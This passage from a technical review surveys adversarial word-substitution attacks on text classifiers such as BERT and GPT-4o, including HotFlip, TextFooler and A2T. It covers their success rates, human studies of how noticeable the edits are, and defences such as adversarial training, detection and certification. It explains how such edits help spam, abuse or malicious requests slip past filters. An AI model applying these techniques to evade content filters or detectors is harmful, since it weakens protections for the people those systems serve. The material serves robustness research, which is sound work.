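| FGSM + nearest word | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 | −34.5 |
| DeepFool + nearest word | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 | −12.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |

FGSM and DeepFool with projection replaced almost the whole text. HotFlip left most words alone, but its replacements often had nothing to do with the originals, which a count of changed words would not show. In one review from the 2021 paper, HotFlip changed "hard to deal with" to "ginko to deal with", while TextFooler replaced "hard" with "tough".

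### HotFlip with strict rules

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied several of these rules when they adapted HotFlip from characters to words. They attacked a convolutional network that labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative. Each new word had to have the same part of speech as the word it replaced and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The attack could not replace stop-words (common words such as "the") or swap a word for another form of the same word.

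One or two replacements per sentence yielded only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one of them, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a remark that *Enigma* is "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The sentence is still a complaint about the film, but the stronger praise for its name made the network misclassify it.

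Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples pose less of a threat to word-based classifiers. The low figure could mean that the network is robust or that the search was too narrow to find its weaknesses. Gong and colleagues take the second view, attributing HotFlip's weak result to the constraints.

Networks of this kind are not robust to arbitrary replacements. In Xu and colleagues' 2020 study, HotFlip cut an LSTM's accuracy on similar film-review sentences from 78.8% to 30.1% by changing one word in each. The networks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Many of the unrestricted replacements may have changed the true sentiment, so the drop may overstate the network's weakness.

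Testing every permitted edit would help settle the question. Berger and colleagues found 0.72 permitted neighbours per word under strict rules, so a 20-word sentence would have about 14 single replacements and 99 pairs of replacements. A computer could run the classifier on all of them in seconds. If few changed the label, the classifier would be robust to those edits, but the test would not cover paraphrases or good synonyms that the rules exclude.

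### Tightening the rules

Morris and colleagues measured the downside of strict rules more systematically. They first tested TextFooler and the genetic attack, collecting ten ratings from crowd workers for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below 4 ("agree").

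The researchers then looked for similarity thresholds that would satisfy readers. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning and compared the answers with the cosine similarities of the word pairs. Based on the results, they raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. After a further test on whole passages, they set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error detected by LanguageTool.

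With the new rules, the average ratings for meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. The table shows the attack success rates against BERT, including those after the researchers removed one of the strict rules.

| Texts | Original rules | All strict rules | No word-similarity rule | No sentence-similarity rule | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
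| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |

Word similarity was by far the most restrictive rule, while the grammar check made little difference once the others were in place.

A more extensive search recovered few of the successes lost under the strict rules. On MR, TextFooler's search succeeded on 10.6% of texts with an average of 27 queries to the model, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% with 4,432 queries. This suggests that few label-changing edits satisfied the rules, and supports Morris and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar.

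Strict rules can also reject good edits. Under the original rules, changing "passable" to "presentable" in "this could be a passable date film" fooled BERT. Many readers would probably accept that change, but the stricter attack found no valid edit of the sentence. The success rate under strict rules therefore probably underestimates how often a careful human attacker could succeed, even using only synonyms.

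### Studies with readers

Li and colleagues' study of TextBugger was much more favourable to the attack. They showed 297 crowd workers a mixture of original and altered film reviews and online comments. The workers labelled 95.5% of the originals correctly and gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label. The workers also marked anything suspicious, and found 30.1% of the attack's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts.

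TextBugger mostly misspells words, though, and readers can usually recover the intended word. In the attacks on commercial services, replacing a whole word was among its least used edits. The 94.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about attacks that rely on word replacement, as most derivative-based attacks do.

Studies of word replacement have produced lower figures. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that crowd workers correctly labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples on QQP, a task about pairs of questions. Poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer", caused most of the problems. Volunteers in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) correctly labelled 77% of altered news articles. Readers can notice a change and still recognise an article's topic, so this figure is weak evidence for the paper's view that most changes are imperceptible.

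The wording of the question put to judges affects the result. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked two judges whether the altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so they asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning.

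In a larger comparison, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) used nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 people to judge texts of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated original texts. They labelled each text, rated its clarity and guessed whether a computer had altered it.

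| Measure | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| Judged computer-altered | 21.43% | 60.33% |
| Clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people put 28.14% of the altered texts in the wrong class. But people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate.

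People gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts but only 55.4% of those from BAE and CLARE, which is barely better than guessing between two labels. BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap. In "The film was ___", both "wonderful" and "terrible" fit, so a word can suit its context and still reverse the label. TextFooler may have done better because it only uses counter-fitted neighbours as replacements.

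Clarity mattered more than grammar when participants judged whether a computer had altered a text. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts with the lowest clarity rating and 25.5% of those with the highest. They were less likely to suspect altered texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than those in which they saw none (73.0%).

People and software also disagreed about grammar. When participants compared altered texts with their originals, they reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that automatic checks cannot replace human judges. Morris and colleagues prefer automatic checks for grammar because grammar follows rules. A checker applies its rules consistently, but an attack can satisfy the checker and still produce sentences that readers find wrong.

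The 2023 study probably included more heavily altered texts than an attacker would normally produce, because it sampled evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. People were more suspicious of texts with more changes. Still, Morris and colleagues found similar levels of suspicion with short film reviews, where workers judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the originals to be computer-altered. With the strict rules, the workers' overall accuracy at telling altered from original sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

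Neither study tested HotFlip. Dyrmishi and colleagues left it out because it did not work with their BERT-based models. Xu and colleagues tested it in two crowd studies. In the 2021 study, workers judged 50 successful examples per method at each of two attack strengths, and HotFlip did worst of the three methods overall. In the 2020 study, the researchers found that all the attacks they tested with readers tended to sacrifice the original sentiment for attack strength. They describe this as a way to "cheat", since the classifier may be right about the sentiment of the new text.

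### Which rules does an attacker need?

The right rules for edits depend on the attacker's goal. A phishing email has to persuade its recipient, so clumsy wording can defeat its purpose. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker also needs correct grammar. But someone posting abuse only has to get past the filter and make the insult understood, as TextBugger's obvious misspelling "shti" does.

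Sometimes readers don't mind obvious changes. Morris and colleagues describe people who download an illegally shared PDF. They know the uploader has altered it to avoid detection, and they accept this as long as the content is intact.

Many attackers also don't need to stay close to a particular original text. A spammer can describe the product differently or write a new message, as long as it still advertises the product. Requiring a cosine similarity of 0.98 to an existing message would exclude many texts that would work just as well. This requirement makes sense for testing whether a classifier treats equivalent sentences alike, but the resulting success rate doesn't measure how easily a spammer could evade the filter.

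The requirement that an edited text keep its true label is harder to drop. If the edits remove the advertising from a message or the abuse from a comment, the filter makes no mistake by letting it through. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the system they have in mind and justify their criteria for that system. In their comparison, no attack was best on every measure, so the choice of criteria can also change which attack looks strongest.

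## How well do these attacks work on current classifiers, and what protects against them?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, gradient-guided word substitution succeeded against transformer classifiers on 16% to 65% of texts. Attacks that only query the model often did better. The figures depend heavily on which replacements the attacker may use and what counts as a success. TextBugger's much higher rates came from older kinds of classifier and are now mainly of historical interest.

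### Results on transformers

The 2016 attack does poorly on newer models. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues ran it on two transformers that sort film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. It succeeded on 40.5% of texts against DistilBERT and 16.4% against RoBERTa. BAE, which takes replacements from a language model and needs no derivatives, reached 52.5% and 55.5%. DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack by Gao and colleagues, reached 57.0% and 48.9%.

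BAE did slightly better against RoBERTa than against DistilBERT, so RoBERTa isn't harder to fool with every attack. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handled steps that the published 2016 algorithm leaves unspecified, such as which word to change first, so that algorithm's result may partly reflect their choices.

A2T, a newer attack from Yoo and Qi's work on adversarial training, ranks words by gradient and replaces them with neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, compared A2T with TextFooler, which ranks words by the effect of deleting them. They fine-tuned ten transformers, including small language models, to recognise hate speech, political bias or gender bias. The table gives the success rates of A2T and TextFooler, in that order, for five of the models.

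| Model (parameters) | Hate speech | Political bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million) | 42.2% / 55.9% | 36.0% / 58.0% | 25.4% / 61.8% |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million) | 29.9% / 42.0% | 28.0% / 43.1% | 26.9% / 73.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 38.2% / 51.4% | 40.3% / 65.2% | 29.3% / 72.4% |
| Gemma 2B (2 billion) | 32.4% / 52.9% | 53.0% / 82.4% | 36.2% / 78.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 34.8% / 44.4% | 43.0% / 75.2% | 29.9% / 72.9% |

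A2T did worse than TextFooler in all 15 cases, with an average success rate of 35% compared with 62%. This gap is weak evidence about the value of gradients, because the two attacks also draw on different synonyms and apply different similarity checks. Morris and colleagues found with TextFooler that such rules can change success rates drastically. Turbal and colleagues suggest that gradient-based attacks have difficulty disturbing a model's internal representations, but A2T edits words, just as TextFooler does, and uses gradients only to choose the order in which it edits them.

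In *WADBERT* (2026), which describes a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, the gradient-guided attack succeeded more often than four query-only attacks. It was a version of A2T that took its replacements from a language model, and it succeeded on 35.1% of requests in the first dataset and 36.3% in the second. The query-only attacks succeeded on 15.8% to 24.5% in the first and 18.6% to 31.3% in the second.

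BAE is the closest comparison, since it also uses a language model and left the requests about as similar to the originals. It succeeded on 20.7% and 22.9%, though it changed somewhat fewer words. These inputs are not ordinary prose, and an edit can stop a malicious request from working, in which case the detector would be right to call it harmless.

*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest of these rates, for an attack on a BERT classifier that labels tweets positive, neutral or negative. The attack ranked words by gradient, tried synonyms with the same part of speech, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. It succeeded on 64.86% of the tweets the classifier had labelled negative, replacing two words on average.

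That figure includes tweets for which the classifier's confidence fell below 0.5, even though it may still have labelled them negative. The printed algorithm also compares each candidate with the latest altered version instead of the original tweet, so a tweet with two replacements could fall below the similarity threshold. In one example, "pretty bad quality" became "awesomely iffy quality".

None of these studies tested the strongest gradient-based methods. Two such methods, TextGrad and an attack by Guo and colleagues that optimises word probabilities, each succeeded on more than 90% of texts when their developers tested them on BERT. The recent figures therefore probably understate what an attacker can do with gradients.

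Researchers have also used token-gradient search on language model prompts. In 2025, some called the method brittle because gradients describe continuous changes, while tokens are discrete.

### Who can compute the derivatives?

Anyone can compute the derivatives of a model whose weights are public. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) covers twenty widely used classifiers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The average success rate of several attacks ranged from 30% to 78%, depending on the classifier.

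Many developers fine-tune a public model and keep the result private, so an attacker knows the starting weights but not the final ones. The model's training history can affect its robustness. When Turbal and colleagues trained RoBERTa on political bias before gender bias, the A2T attack's success rate on gender bias rose from 24.8% to 37.4%. Training on another dataset first made RoBERTa more vulnerable in all 12 of their comparisons, but made Phi-2 more vulnerable in only five of 12.

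If the weights are private, the attacker can use a substitute model. Wang and colleagues did this to attack GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which users can only query. They had the target model label 50 texts, grouped the results into three broad classes, and trained a small transformer to predict the class. They then replaced words with synonyms to mislead the substitute.

Wang and colleagues first tested the attack with one altered version of each text. It succeeded against GPT-4o on 40.8% of short messages about emotions and 32.0% of film reviews, and against GPT-4.1 on 50.3% and 50.8%, respectively. When they tried five versions of each text, at least one worked in 56% to 81% of cases. The method ranks words by the effect of deleting them, not by derivatives, so the results show that adversarial texts transfer but don't measure how much derivatives help.

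These success rates count any change of answer, including a change from "negative" to "very negative". The models could also answer with words outside the list of labels, so replying "happy" instead of "joy" might count as well. Wang and colleagues give no baseline for how often random synonym swaps change the answer.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In tests of *SEEM* (2025), an attack on how language models choose software tools, texts built on GPT-3.5 transferred well to the smaller models Llama and Vicuna, but texts built on those models had little effect on GPT-3.5.

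A classifier's developer always has white-box access and can use derivatives to run these attacks and look for failures before release. If the attacks often succeed, the developer has found a weakness and can use the resulting examples for training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label altered texts correctly. Ideally, the developer would choose the weights θ that give the lowest total loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

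min_θ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y)

Here A(x) is the set of permitted versions of text x, and y is the correct label. Finding the worst version takes too long, so developers use the worst one that an attack can find quickly. They can edit the text or shift its embeddings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on their character-level news classifier. HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of articles before adversarial training, 87.43% after training with noise added to the embeddings, and 69.32% after training on real edits. Real edits lowered the success rate almost three times as much as noise, but they had an advantage because the test used the same attack as the training. Despite this advantage, training on real edits did not stop HotFlip from succeeding on more than two-thirds of the articles.

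Training on shifted embeddings covers only vectors within a set distance of the original. In the earlier example, a limit of 0.5 would cover replacing "dull" with "drab", which is 0.14 away, but not with "superb", which is 2.0 away. A limit large enough to include "superb" would also include many vectors that don't belong to any word.

Shifting embeddings is fast because each training step needs only a gradient and no search through words. This makes it attractive for large language models, where it is called continuous adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that Xhonneux and colleagues extended it to text-generating models in 2024. It often improved resistance to several families of attack, but it made the models less effective at their tasks. MixAT, from 2025, combines shifted embeddings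 with paraphrased adversarial texts. The two complement each other, but combining them often reduces performance too.

Tamber and colleagues studied models that score texts, such as search systems and the reward models used to train chatbots. For real edits, they penalise the model whenever an altered text x′ scores higher than the original x:

penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here, s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty. For embeddings, they start from a random shift within a set radius, take one gradient step that raises the loss, and then train on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss after the shift.

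Training against one attack often failed to protect against others. Training with a combination of misspellings, HotFlip edits, shifted embeddings and inserted text gave stronger protection, and could protect against an attack better than the single method designed for it. The combined training could also improve performance on the main task, unlike the methods for text-generating models. These results come from scoring models, which rank texts instead of assigning labels, so they may not carry over fully to classifiers.

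Turbal and colleagues had less success with a small amount of adversarial data. They trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the data. After the last stage, A2T's success rate was 26.4% on gender bias, compared with 33.1% without adversarial training, and 28.2% on political bias, compared with 29.7%. But the rate on hate speech was higher with adversarial training, at 25.3% compared with 21.6%, which conflicts with their conclusion that adversarial training consistently improves robustness.

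Another option is to change the network's structure. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) describes a model with built-in monotonicity, the property that raising an input never lowers the output. HotFlip raised this model's loss by an average of 5.2%, compared with 16.2% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The results were identical across three random seeds, but all three runs attacked the same trained model, so they don't show whether another training run would give the same benefit. Because the model generates text, the figures measure loss rather than changed labels.

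### Detecting altered texts

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise altered texts. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), the method by Tuck and Verma, relies on their finding that adversarial texts are unusually unstable when words are masked. It has four steps:

1. Rank the words by the size of their gradients and select the top 20.
2. Mask each selected word in turn and measure how far the model's representation of the text moves.
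3. List the importance and sensitivity of every word in the order of the text, entering zeros for words outside the top 20.
4. Give both lists to a small LSTM that reads in both directions and has learned to separate altered from unaltered texts.

The representation e is the average of the model's final-layer vectors. If eₖ is the representation after masking word k, the sensitivity is

sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ)

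In Tuck and Verma's illustration, an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible" in a short film review. Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original.

The tests of the method used IMDB, Yelp and AG News, with RoBERTa and a related transformer, DeBERTa, as the classifiers. Half the test texts were successful adversarial examples. The table shows detection accuracy averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. TextShield is an earlier detector based on gradients, and the sharpness method measures how steeply the loss can rise near the input.

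| Attack | GPS with gradients | GPS with random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

GPS did best against DeepWordBug's misspellings and less well against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context. Tuck and Verma report accuracy above 85%, but it was lower in five of the 18 settings, all with BERT-Attack. The lowest accuracy was 75.5%, on IMDB reviews with DeBERTa.

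The detector usually worked on datasets, classifiers and attacks that were absent from its training. Tuck and Verma measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered texts detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector trained on Yelp scored 0.883 on Yelp and 0.878 on IMDB. However, one trained on DeepWordBug scored 0.943 on that attack and only 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

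All three attacks in these tests choose words without using derivatives, so it is unclear how well GPS would detect HotFlip or A2T. The detector needs examples of altered texts for training and white-box access to the classifier, which the developer already has.

Testing on an equal mix of altered and original texts also makes a detector look more useful than it would be if attacks were rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of altered texts and 90% of original ones, and one text in 1,000 is altered. Among 100,000 texts, it would catch 90 of the 100 altered ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

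### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can appear effective because the attacker did not take it into account. Hummel and colleagues give an example with their digit classifier. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like those of FGSM and keeps the total change within a limit. With a limit of 0.15, the attack reduced accuracy to 32.47%, just over half the accuracy under FGSM. Rounding every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification raised accuracy to 46.56%.

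But Hummel and colleagues had built the altered images against the classifier without rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding could in principle find changes that survive it, because the limit of 0.15 is more than twice the gap between brightness levels. They present the defence only as an illustration and warn that many apparent defences fail against attacks adapted to them.

Defensive distillation failed in this way when Wiyatno and Xu switched their attack from probabilities to logits.

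Text defences need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the altered messages about emotions before classification. This cut the attack's success rate from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. They had not designed the altered messages to survive paraphrasing, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

Tuck and Verma likewise tested attacks designed to mislead only the classifier. A stricter test would let the attacker try to mislead both the classifier and the detector at once. Attacks can also target the detector itself, and *RedHerring Attack* (2025) presents one for testing how reliable detectors are.

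A test also needs to give the attacker enough attempts. Tamber and colleagues scored 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 candidates per text. They found that models could seem more robust than they were when the attack had fewer attempts.

### Certified bounds

Certification proves that no permitted edit can change the label, so the result holds whatever method the attacker uses, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

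The proof is simple for a classifier that adds up one score per word. Suppose a text has ten words and each has five permitted replacements. There are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible texts. Because each word contributes independently, the developer can find the most damaging choice at each position and add up the results, which requires only 60 word scores. If the classifier still predicts the original label in this worst case, it does so for all 60 million texts.

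The words interact in a deep network, so the developer has to calculate a limit on the combined effect. One approach uses a growth bound, which limits how quickly an output can change:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Σₖ Mₖ · |dₖ|

Here d is the displacement, and Mₖ is an upper bound on the absolute derivative for coordinate k over the whole region that the edits can reach. A guarantee needs this bound, whereas the first-order estimate uses only the derivatives at one point. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses a growth bound matrix for this problem, and *S-GBT* (2026) uses a smooth growth bound tensor.

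The earlier example with curvature shows why the bounds can be too loose. Suppose the negative logit leads by 2 and the other logits stay fixed. Replacing "dull" with "drab" can change the negative logit by at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32, so the label cannot change. Between "dull" and "superb", the first derivative reaches 4, and the bound is 4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 8.02, which is more than 2 and so guarantees nothing. But this replacement raises the negative logit by 1.02, so the label stays the same.

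Random masking gives a different kind of guarantee and doesn't require derivatives. Zeng and colleagues proposed a method of this type in 2021. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with a different random set of words masked, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

Suppose each copy keeps 10 of 100 words and an attacker replaces three. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced words is

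(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727

Those copies are unchanged, so the attack can affect at most 27.3% of the votes. With two classes, the original label is safe if it had more than 77.3% of the votes. The developer has to estimate that share from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It covers any three replacements, including words that are not synonyms. However, the classifier gets only a tenth of the text at a time, which can make it less accurate.

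A certificate covers only the kinds of edits it was computed for, so a guarantee against synonym replacement doesn't protect against paraphrases, inserted sentences or misspellings. The list of synonyms can also contain mistakes. If it includes "pricey" as a replacement for "cheap", a classifier can be certified because it treats praise and complaints about a price as the same.
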